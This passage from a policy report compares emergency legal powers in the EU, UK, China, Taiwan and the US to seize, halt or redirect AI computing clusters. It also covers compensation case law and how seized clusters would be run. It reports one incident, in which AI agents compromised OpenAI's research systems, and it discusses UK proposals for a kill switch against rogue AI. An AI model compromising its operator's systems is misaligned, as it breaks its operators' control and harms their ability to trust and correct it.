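- The shortages are preventing the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products, badly enough to do serious harm to critical sectors such as energy, health or digital infrastructure.

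The Commission assesses the evidence, consults a board of national representatives and proposes activating the crisis stage. Ministers from the member states then vote on the proposal in the Council. Approval requires a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council can activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months and extend it if the shortage continues.

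During the crisis stage, the Commission can require any company in the chip supply chain to report its production capacity and current disruptions. That would include ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every leading-edge chip factory needs. The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000 for misleading it or missing the deadline, whether deliberately or through gross negligence.

The Commission can also issue priority-rated orders, which work much like American rated orders but bind far fewer companies. They cover companies whose factories have a special status under the Act and companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. The buyer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must already have tried to protect itself against the shortage. The Commission must first hear the company's objections, set a fair price, and drop the order if the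 company cannot fill it or would suffer particular hardship.

A factory that ignores an order can owe up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual sales of €2 billion, that is about €82,000 a day, or €1.8 million for a month. A manufacturer might rather pay that than let down its largest customer.

If at least two member states ask, the Commission can buy chips on behalf of every government that wants to take part. It can also finance production in exchange for a priority right to the output.

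These powers would do little for a government short of AI compute. They do not cover cloud companies, so the Commission could not use them to reserve chips already in a data centre. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, so the Commission also could not order new AI processors from a European factory. Europe is stronger in power electronics and photonics, so a priority order might help a server maker waiting for those parts.

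*Chips Act 2.0*, a proposal published in June 2026, would repeal and replace the 2023 law. It would keep the crisis stage but let the Commission demand information earlier, when it sees a risk of serious disruption. The Commission could send these early requests to any company in the chip business that sells products or services in the EU, including Nvidia. The proposal also gives the highest priority to an advanced European chip factory, although pilot production might not start until sometime between 2030 and 2033.

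### Whether the EU's general emergency law covers the cloud

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) deals more generally with crises that disrupt trade between member states. It has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Eurovent's *Single market safeguards*. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*, states that the act covers goods and services but not semiconductors, medicines, energy or defence items.

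Cloud computing is a service, so it appears to fall within the Act. In an emergency the Council could list cloud services as crisis-relevant, which would help the Commission gather information about capacity and keep member states from obstructing cross-border supply. But the Act's strongest tool, a request that a company prioritize certain orders, applies to goods, and the company can decline it. The Commission therefore could not use the Act to make Microsoft move customers off a cluster in Ireland.

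The power to direct processing time lies largely with national governments. France's defence code, for example, lets the government requisition any goods or services it needs to counter a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation.

### Britain's emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary laws in an emergency. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay.

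An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to communications, transport or health services. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen. The regulations must also be urgent and proportionate, and they must be necessary because existing law might be too slow or too weak.

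An AI-driven attack on the electricity grid would easily qualify, but a research agency's shortage of chips would not. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in four months probably would not qualify either.

Once the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. The statute specifically allows them to requisition or confiscate property, "with or without compensation", and to prohibit particular activities. A minister could take over a data centre, assign its chips to the health service or order its operator to stop a training run. The regulations cannot impose military service, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act, and the maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months.

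The main safeguard is a time limit. Suppose a minister makes regulations on 1 March and puts them before Parliament on 2 March. They lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses have approved them, and at the end of 30 March even if approved. Parliament can end them earlier only if both Houses pass a resolution. The government can make new regulations when the old ones expire, but holding 20,000 chips for 90 days would take three sets, each approved separately by both Houses.

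Ministers did not use Part 2 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. Using it against a data centre would therefore be untested and unusual.

### The argument over a British kill switch

Several British politicians have tried to add a power designed for AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to better protect essential and digital services. The campaign group ControlAI helped to propose a new clause, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency" (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* counts more than ten supporters from several parties. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’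 to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. It said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed abroad, according to a BBC report carried by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

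That argument is good when British users reach a model over the internet from servers in Virginia. It is much weaker when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, since shutting down the building could stop an attack or at least slow it. However, the Civil Contingencies Act probably already allows such a shutdown in a true emergency, which is a problem for the amendment's supporters. The case for a dedicated power is that officials could settle in advance who gives the order, which operators receive it and how they carry it out.

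Ministers have not ruled out every new control. A week before the rejection was reported, Howse (2026) wrote in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment about AI cyber security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. To test a foreign company's model, British officials would still need the company's cooperation or penalties they could enforce against its business in Britain.

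Clause 43 of the bill, as it stood in committee, would also give ministers a more general power to direct regulated companies on national security grounds. Because the bill concerns the security of networks, this power is better suited to dealing with a hacked data centre than a lawful training run. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026) records that a minister answered "Yes" when the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, after MPs received a letter about it.

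A UK bill would require data centre operators to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords were due to consider the latest Commons amendments on 7 December.

### China

China's 2010 National Defence Mobilization Law applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on full or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can start mobilising before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

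After mobilisation begins, officials can requisition "civilian resources" if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organisations or individuals use for production, services or daily life. A data centre clearly fits that definition, which covers equipment used to provide services as well as to manufacture goods. Every organisation has a duty to accept a requisition, and foreign ownership is no exemption, so officials could requisition a foreign company's servers in Shanghai as well as Alibaba's.

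The Chinese government must return what it requisitioned when it has finished using it. It must also pay compensation for equipment that it loses or cannot repair, and for direct economic losses. If a requisition delayed a developer's model by six months, the developer might struggle to show that the lost sales were a "direct" loss. Chinese courts can hear disputes about requisition and compensation, but the law on suing the government excludes acts of state in national defence, and officials would probably argue that a wartime requisition was such an act.

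Two peacetime arrangements would make it easier for China to requisition compute. Its mobilisation law provides for regular surveys of what the country could mobilise, so officials can count chips before any emergency. China is also building a national computing network for economic reasons. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, concentrates new data centres in eight regional hubs. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing capacity under common standards, with rules and identifiers in place by 2026 and a broadly nationwide system by 2028.

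Both are plans for a market in spare capacity, not orders to mobilise it. But a scheduler that tracks which chips are idle and can send work to them would be just as useful to a military planner. It would help most with running trained models and other work that can be split into small jobs. A network that joins Huawei chips in Guizhou to Nvidia chips near Beijing would not suit a large training run.

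### Taiwan

Taiwan's president can order full or partial mobilisation by emergency decree, in war or when war is imminent. The cabinet must approve the decree, and it lapses unless the legislature confirms it within ten days. The All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act requires ministries to prepare for this in peacetime by surveying supplies and factories and drawing up plans. Under the National Defense Act, the government can requisition property and the people who operate it, even for an exercise, if it pays appropriate compensation.

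A decree could therefore put the chipmaker TSMC under government direction. It could require TSMC to fill domestic orders first or hold finished chips awaiting export. Foreign customers would have little recourse. Nvidia, for example, might have a claim under its contract, but supply contracts usually excuse a manufacturer that cannot deliver because of war or a government order.

Taiwan would have good reasons not to redirect much of this production. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, so new orders would not help in the first weeks of a war. TSMC also makes chips to its customers' designs, and half-finished Nvidia processors would be of little use in missiles or radios. Taiwan would also need the export income and the goodwill of its customers' governments. Foreign buyers are more likely to lose their chips because of a blockade, a power cut or the call-up of engineers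 who are reservists than because of a Taiwanese priority order.

Taiwan can restrict chip exports without mobilising. In September 2025 it announced limits on sales to South Africa during a dispute over its representative office there, but it suspended them within days.

### The four systems compared

| | Trigger | What officials can direct | Payment | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Chips Act) | Council vote on a severe chip shortage | Certain chip factories in the EU, but no data centres | Fair and reasonable price | Company's right to be heard; EU courts |
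| United Kingdom | Urgent threat of serious damage | Almost any property or activity in the areas the regulations name | Optional under the Act, subject to human rights law | Approval by both Houses within 7 days; courts |
| China | Mobilisation over a threat to sovereignty or security | Facilities, equipment and materials of any organisation in the country | Direct losses and damage | Courts, except for acts of state |
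| Taiwan | President's emergency decree | Whatever the decree covers, including factories | Appropriate compensation for requisitioned property | Legislature within 10 days |

China could probably seize a working cluster with the fewest legal obstacles. Britain could do it nearly as fast but would have to defend the decision in Parliament within a week. The EU's procedure has the most safeguards and would be the least useful for compute, partly because member states have kept most defence powers.

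### Where the orders stop

None of these governments can requisition chips in another country. A British minister can take over a data centre in Slough but not the Virginia servers that answer most requests from British users. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, users in Europe also lost access, and no European emergency law could have restored it.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. The government feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. But Nexperia sent most of its European-made chips to China for packaging. China blocked exports from the Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order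 in November. It had legal authority over the head office and the European factories, but it could not make the Chinese plant ship anything.

A government has some power over facilities that its companies own abroad. The US government can order an American company to use its foreign factories or data centres, as it did with 3M's masks, but the host government can give the same company a conflicting order. Under the EU Chips Act, a chip company in the EU that receives a priority order from another government must tell the Commission or risk a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign order significantly affects a critical sector during a crisis, the Commission can impose a priority order of its own. An American-owned factory in Ireland could then face two compulsory orders for the same production line. The EU order would protect it from customers' claims for broken contracts, but not from prosecution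 in the United States.

A government with few chips of its own gets more from arrangements it makes before a crisis. It can keep a reserve of servers at home, agree with an ally on whose orders come first, or pay a manufacturer early for a guaranteed share of its output.

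## Courts, constitutional limits and payment for what is taken

If an American president took over a computing cluster, the constitutional questions in court would be whether he had the power to take it and how much the government had to pay. The main precedents involve steel mills, a warehouse, a laundry and several mines.

### The steel seizure

The leading case on presidential power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). After months of failed pay talks, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger troops, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States.

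Truman could have used the Taft-Hartley Act to send the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as anti-labour, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He could also have tried the requisition power then still in the DPA. His lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" and argued that a president has inherent power to avert a national catastrophe.

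On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither granted it. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour emergencies in 1947 and rejected it. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theatre of war, but thought keeping factories open at home was a job for lawmakers. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

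Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general when the Army seized the Inglewood aircraft plant in 1941. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote that undefined presidential powers have "practical advantages and grave dangers". He described three levels of power:

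- **Highest:** Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.
- **Uncertain:** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, so the outcome may depend on events.
- **Lowest:** The action conflicts with what Congress has decided, so the president can rely only on powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest level.

### Applying the levels to a cluster

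If a president sent the Army to take over a data centre in Texas and cited only his position as commander in chief, his lawyers would argue that the case falls in the uncertain level because Congress has passed no law about seizing computers. The owner would point to the DPA's expired requisition title and to the two surviving seizure laws, which apply only after a company has disobeyed an order. Ignoring those conditions would resemble what Truman did, and the president would probably lose. He would be most likely to win if an attack were under way, for example if the machines were disabling the electricity grid.

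If the Commerce Department "allocated" an entire data center to the Pentagon under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the government would claim that presidential authority was at its strongest, because the Act lets the president allocate "facilities". A court would first have to decide whether allocating a facility includes taking it over. If it does not, the government would lack statutory authority for the takeover, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

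The Act's history and the major questions doctrine both favour an owner who argues that the allocation power does not permit a takeover. In 1952 the Act contained both the allocation power and the requisition power, and Truman's lawyers did not claim that either authorised seizing the steel mills. If allocating a facility already included taking it over, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate requisition title. A judge would more readily accept an allocation order requiring the existing operator to run particular work for the military than one taking over the facility.

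### What the government pays for temporary use

The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The government clearly owes payment when it occupies or uses property itself, even for a few months.

In 1942 the Army took over a Chicago warehouse that General Motors had leased for 20 years and filled with car parts. The company had to clear about 93,000 square feet in days. A jury awarded it $38,597.86, roughly the ordinary rent for a year. But General Motors was still paying its landlord about that much, and it offered to prove that moving out had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost over $31,000 of fixtures.

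In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when the government temporarily takes space from a long-term tenant, it owes the price such a tenant would charge a short-term occupant, not the ordinary long-term rent. Moving costs could help prove that price, and the government owed extra for the fixtures. The Court excluded compensation for lost goodwill and other harm to the business.

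The same method would work for chips. Taking 100,000 of them for 90 days comes to 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 90 × 24). The table shows the bill at different prices for an Nvidia H100.

| Price per chip-hour | Source of the price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Assumption | $432 million |
| $2.74 | Actual deals, mid-October 2026 | $592 million |
| $2.82 | SemiAnalysis index | $609 million |
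| $3.53 | Advertised prices, mid-October 2026 | $762 million |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average across many cloud providers, combined with a survey of contract prices. A court would probably give more weight to actual deals than to advertised prices.

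The length of the contract matters even more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, estimated that AI data centres earn about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. If $2.74 is a fair short-term price, paying at the five-year rate would cut the $592 million to roughly $140 million to $280 million. The General Motors rule should stop the government from paying that lower rate.

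The parties would also have reason to dispute the date of the taking, because each ten-cent fall in the hourly price reduces the compensation by $21.6 million. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late 2026.

In a footnote to the General Motors case, the Court declined to say whether the government could condemn a service, "such as the furnishing of heat and light". The precedent fits the taking of machines well, but it may not cover processing time that a cloud company's staff continue to supply, because that is closer to a service.

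### Who receives the money

A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider might receive no compensation if the government takes them. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant whose lease ended automatically if the government took the building had given up its claim to compensation. A developer should check its cloud contract for a similar clause.

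Even without one, the developer would need to show that it had a right to particular machines. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year. A customer with a valuable contract for some of that plate got nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A lease on a named cluster resembles General Motors' warehouse, but a promise of "20,000 chips" from anywhere in a provider's network is more like Omnia's contract for steel. Because section 707 shields the cloud company, a developer with only such a promise might be unable to recover from either the company or the government.

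### Lost customers and a late model

The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. The Army kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the owners stayed as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond normal wear, but nothing for the loss of customers who had gone elsewhere.

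In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that compensation for the Army's temporary takeover of a laundry could include the value of its customer lists. The government had in practice stopped the company from using the lists throughout the takeover, so it owed whatever their temporary use would have been worth to a buyer. The company had to prove that value with "solid evidence". The dissenters objected that the Army had no use for the lists and had never used them.

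An AI company that lost all its serving capacity could make a similar claim for subscribers who switched to a rival. It would have good evidence, including years of revenue and records of what it spent to attract those subscribers. A company that lost one cluster out of ten would have a weaker claim, because it could have kept its customers by reallocating its remaining capacity.

Losses from a delayed model are harder to recover. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day after costs, and the government's use of its chips delays the launch by 90 days. The expected loss is $900 million, more than the rent at any price in the table. A court would probably treat this as harm to the business and award nothing for it, because the developer still has its saved copy of the half-trained model, so the government has not taken the model, and because nobody can be sure what the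 model would have earned.

When the government takes over a business and runs it, courts may also have to decide who bears the operating losses. In 1943, the U.S. government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 during the five months of federal control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of only $2,241.26, mostly for a pay rise that the government had ordered.

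Five justices supported the award but disagreed about why. Four thought that the government had made itself the proprietor and should bear the losses as any owner would. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made it pay only for losses it had caused. The other four would have awarded nothing. A frontier developer that was already losing money should not count on the Treasury to cover its usual losses during a seizure.

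### Why a halt may cost the government nothing

The closest precedent for an order to stop AI training is the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which required non-essential gold mines to shut down within 60 days. The Board wanted to save equipment and hoped that the miners would move to copper mines, but few did. The order lasted until June 1945, and the government estimated that compensating the owners could cost $30 million to $60 million.

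In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal government owed no compensation to the owners of gold mines it had ordered closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for the war effort. Officials had not occupied the mines or used the machinery, and the Court treated the losses as a side effect of reasonable wartime regulation. An order that shut down large training runs to free electricity or engineers for defence work would look much like the order that closed the mines.

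An order based on danger might be easier still to defend. In 1986 federal inspectors found that a West Virginia coal mine was making the ground above it sink, and they ordered the operator to stop until it dealt with the threat to public safety. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the owners claimed that the order was a taking. They lost because their mining rights had never included a right to endanger the public. Officials who halted a training run would need comparable evidence of danger, which is harder to produce for a model than for sinking ground.

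Courts use two main tests to separate a taking from regulation. If the government physically takes or occupies property, it normally has to pay. If it only restricts what the owner does, courts apply three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

- How large is the economic loss?
- How far does the restriction upset expectations on which the owner reasonably invested?
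- Does the restriction resemble a physical takeover, or a general rule for the public good?

On the first factor, a 90-day halt uses up about 5% of a chip's working life if the chip lasts five years. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat even a 32-month building ban as automatically a taking. A developer with a six-month lease would have a stronger case, since the same halt would take up half the lease.

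It is less clear whether the government must pay for set-asides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when federal rules made growers hand over part of their raisin crop. A cloud company that must keep 30% of its chips free still owns and holds them, but it could argue that it has lost their use as completely as the growers lost the use of their raisins.

These rules give officials a financial reason to describe an order as a halt. Using 100,000 chips for 90 days might cost the government $592 million, while leaving them idle might cost it nothing. But if the Pentagon started running its own work on the idle chips a week later, the owner would have a good argument that the halt was a taking.

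### Forced changes to a model

If the government tried to make a company retrain a model without its safety restrictions, the company could also raise a free-speech claim. Rozenshtein sets out the argument that choosing what a model will and won't do is an editorial decision, so forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, although several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

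The government can reasonably distinguish *Moody*, which concerned what social media companies showed the public. The answers of a model inside a classified system reach nobody outside the government, and no one would mistake them for the company's opinions. Courts have also allowed limits on software because of what it does, even while accepting that code can be speech. Removing a model's restriction on controlling a drone looks more like a change to what the software does than to what it expresses.

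The company's claim therefore seems stronger for restrictions on what a model will say or argue for than for restrictions on what equipment it may operate. The claim would be weaker still if the government only wanted to drop a contract term, because the company would not have to make anything. Anthropic's win in San Francisco doesn't settle whether training a model is speech, because the company's public criticism is speech either way.

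### How fast a court can act

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, occasionally within hours. It usually lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a preliminary injunction can then stay in force until the case ends. The company must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair later. The judge also weighs the effect on the government and the public.

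In the steel case, the government argued that the companies could claim compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and partly because the damage to a working business is hard to measure. The $900 million loss from a late model may be too speculative for a compensation award, but under the Court's reasoning that uncertainty would help an AI developer seek an injunction.

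The mining case supports the same conclusion. The Court noted that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, not compensation. A developer that thinks a halt is a pretext should therefore sue for an injunction at once rather than wait and seek compensation later.

A developer that quickly wins a court challenge to a seizure may still be without its chips for weeks. The steel companies obtained an injunction 22 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended it the same day, and the Supreme Court ruled on day 55. On that timetable, a developer whose cluster the government had taken for 90 days would regain it for only the last 35 days.

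### Why a threat can be enough

That delay gives officials leverage even when their legal case is weak. Suppose a developer would certainly win in court eventually, but sees a 20% chance that the government will take its cluster and hold it for 55 days before then. If the developer would lose $10 million a day and could not recover that money in court, its expected loss is 0.2 × 55 × $10 million = $110 million. It would be better off making any concession that costs less than that to avoid the seizure.

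A threat alone is also hard to challenge, because judges usually want an actual order to review. However, the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. Officials can also withdraw an order before any court rules on it, as Commerce did in June with its order on Anthropic's models.

Secrecy can extend the pressure to other companies. Just Security noted that, because Commerce had not published its reasons for the June order, some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic. Competitors cannot tell which of their own plans might bring a similar order, so they have a reason to ask officials before launching anything.

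## Whether seized computing equipment works without its owners' staff

A government with a lawful claim to a cluster would still need people who could run it. In both world wars, officials mostly left the managers of seized businesses in their jobs. They would have at least as much reason to do so with a cluster, because the people who keep it working often work for several companies, and a government order may bind only one of those companies.

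### What a cluster needs besides chips

| What it needs | Who usually controls it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling controls | The data centre operator, which may be the cloud company or its landlord | Chips slow down or shut off within minutes to avoid overheating |
| Network configuration | The cloud company | Chips cannot exchange results, so large jobs fail |
| A scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips | The cloud company or the tenant | Staff have to place each job by hand |
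| Drivers and firmware, the low-level software that operates the chips | The chip supplier writes them and the cloud company installs them | Existing versions keep working, but nobody fixes new faults |
| Access keys and passwords | Each company holds its own | The new crew cannot log in or read encrypted files |
| Spare parts | The cloud company, with new stock from chip and server makers | Working capacity shrinks |
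| Model weights, training code and data | The tenant, usually a developer | The cluster can do other work but cannot run the tenant's model |

Google fills all of these roles when it trains a model on its own chips. More often, several companies share them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia chips that five companies operated together. SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, Nvidia supported the hardware and VAST Data provided the storage.

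When the companies first tried to train on 60 servers at once, the job took more than eight hours to start. Tests on two to four servers had shown no problem, and the traffic at each server looked normal. They found the cause only by comparing data from every layer of the system. Together, the servers were sending the storage system many small, scattered requests instead of a few large ones. Changes to the training files and the storage system cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes.

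A government that took over that cluster with only SK Telecom's staff would probably have seen a slow start without knowing why. A small rehearsal would not have revealed the problem.

Not having the encryption keys could be an even bigger obstacle. Cloud companies usually encrypt stored data, and a tenant can hold the key itself. Soldiers who occupied the building would then have the disks containing a model but no way to read it. If they cut the power by mistake, they would also lose the working copy in the chips' memory, along with any progress since the last save.

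### How often clusters fail

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions, but automated recovery kept it making progress more than 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for Meta, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives them for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

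| Training run | Unexpected interruptions | Share of time making progress |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 chips (2024) | About 8 a day | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 9,600 chips for three months | No figure for this run alone | Up to 97% |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | About 9 a day | 95–97% |
| Meta, about 100,000 chips, older recovery method | One every 18 minutes, or 80 a day | 44% |
| Meta, about 100,000 chips, newer recovery method | One every 18 minutes, or 80 a day | 80% |

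In an ordinary training run, one broken chip stops all the others. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that the software then has to find the fault, rebuild the network connections, and load the last saved copy of the model, in that order, and that rebuilding the connections takes longer as the cluster grows.

On a cluster of 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers needed up to 10 minutes to recover from each failure, which left 8 minutes of training before the next one. Their newer method divides the cluster into groups and restarts only the group with the fault while the others keep training. A job that needs 90 days of uninterrupted computing would take about 113 days with the newer method and 205 days with the older one.

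Most of these failures don't need an engineer's attention, at least right away. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip run, and software usually found the faulty server and removed it. The main exceptions were 37 of the 678 interruptions, in which a server produced wrong numbers, often without reporting a fault. Engineers spent several hours to several days on each investigation and traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, the only sign was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters.

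Automation worked less well on Lablup's smaller cluster. Automatic restarts eventually succeeded in four of 12 episodes (33%), compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. The training job needed 60 working servers and the cluster had 63, so a fourth broken server would stop the job until somebody repaired or replaced one.

If the owner's staff left but their software kept working, a large cluster could probably continue its existing jobs for days. How much longer they ran would depend on how quickly the cluster ran out of spares and whether it developed a fault the software could not diagnose.

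### Three kinds of takeover

Renting standard chips through the existing operator is by far the easiest option. The cloud company's staff keep the machines running, and the government brings its own model and software, as any customer would. Many engineers outside the company know how to use Nvidia's chips.

Even standard chips take some work to set up and run. When Upstage started using Nvidia's new B200 chips in 2025, a common programming tool did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the chips needed. Training throughput also fell by 22% when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, until engineers retuned it.

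Taking over a Google data centre without Google's staff would be much harder. Google designs its own TPU chips and writes much of the software that connects them and assigns their work. Outside developers such as Anthropic know how to train models on TPUs, but they rely on Google to operate the machines. Google also controls the supply of replacement chips. The systems that manage logins or scheduling may be in another building. A government would have to keep Google's engineers or recruit former ones.

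A company can also build its own software around standard chips. Meta's engineers modified Nvidia's communication software and wrote their own recovery method and diagnostic tool. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. An Nvidia engineer could repair Meta's chips but would have to learn this software from Meta's staff or documents. If a new crew could not operate the newer recovery method, the share of time a 100,000-chip run spends training might fall back from 80% to 44%.

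Continuing another company's training run is the hardest of the three. The new staff need the weights, code and data, and have to know what the developer planned to do next. Upstage, for example, trained its model on passages of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then 32,000, then 100,000, and reduced the number of passages in each training step from 13,440 to 480. ByteDance's engineers keep changing the data, algorithms and code during runs that last for months. Their recovery system can undo recent code changes, because human error sometimes breaks a run.

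A crew with only the latest saved copy of a model would have to guess at the original staff's training plans and might not notice for weeks that the model was learning badly. If officials wanted the model for urgent military work, they would do better to run the saved copy as it is than to try to finish training it.

The table gives rough estimates of what a government could achieve.

| | First day | First month | First year |
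|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chips, existing operator | Run small jobs and serve a model it already has | Run large jobs after full-scale tests | Use the cluster routinely |
| Company-designed chips, owner's staff gone | Keep the power, the cooling and perhaps existing jobs going | Run simple jobs, if former staff help | Run large jobs less efficiently, with fewer working chips |
| Another company's training run | Copy the saved model, if someone supplies the keys | Resume training, if most of the developer's team stays | Finish the model, or train a new one with its own team |

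OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that these estimates are not too pessimistic. After AI agents compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service it used to run training software, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's staff already knew the systems they were securing, whereas a government crew would have to replace passwords and look for hidden ways in while still learning how the cluster worked.

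### Ordering a company is easier than ordering its engineers

Because the DPA's contract power does not cover employment contracts, a cloud company's engineers could resign after the company accepted an order. If half of them did, the company would have to fill the order as far as it could with the rest, and prosecutors would have trouble showing that it had wilfully disobeyed.

The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has relied on it to strike down laws that punished workers for leaving a job while they owed their employer money. Even the strike laws of the 1940s protected the right to quit. The Smith-Connally Act made it a crime to instigate a strike at a seized plant, but not to stop working there. Taft-Hartley contains a similar protection, so a court can suspend a strike but cannot force an individual engineer to stay.

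Officials have more power to compel information than labor. Under section 705 of the DPA, a former engineer might have to explain how a network works, but would not have to come back and repair it.

Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld conscription in 1918, but Congress let the power to draft people lapse in 1973 and would have to restore it. The president can also call up reservists. In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as officers, including some from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, but running a cluster depends more on network engineers and technicians.

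Paying staff to stay would probably work better than threatening them. Many engineers at AI companies own shares in their employer, so a takeover that reduced its value would give them a reason to leave, and competitors would be keen to hire them. A government could offer bonuses and promise to return the business to its owners quickly.

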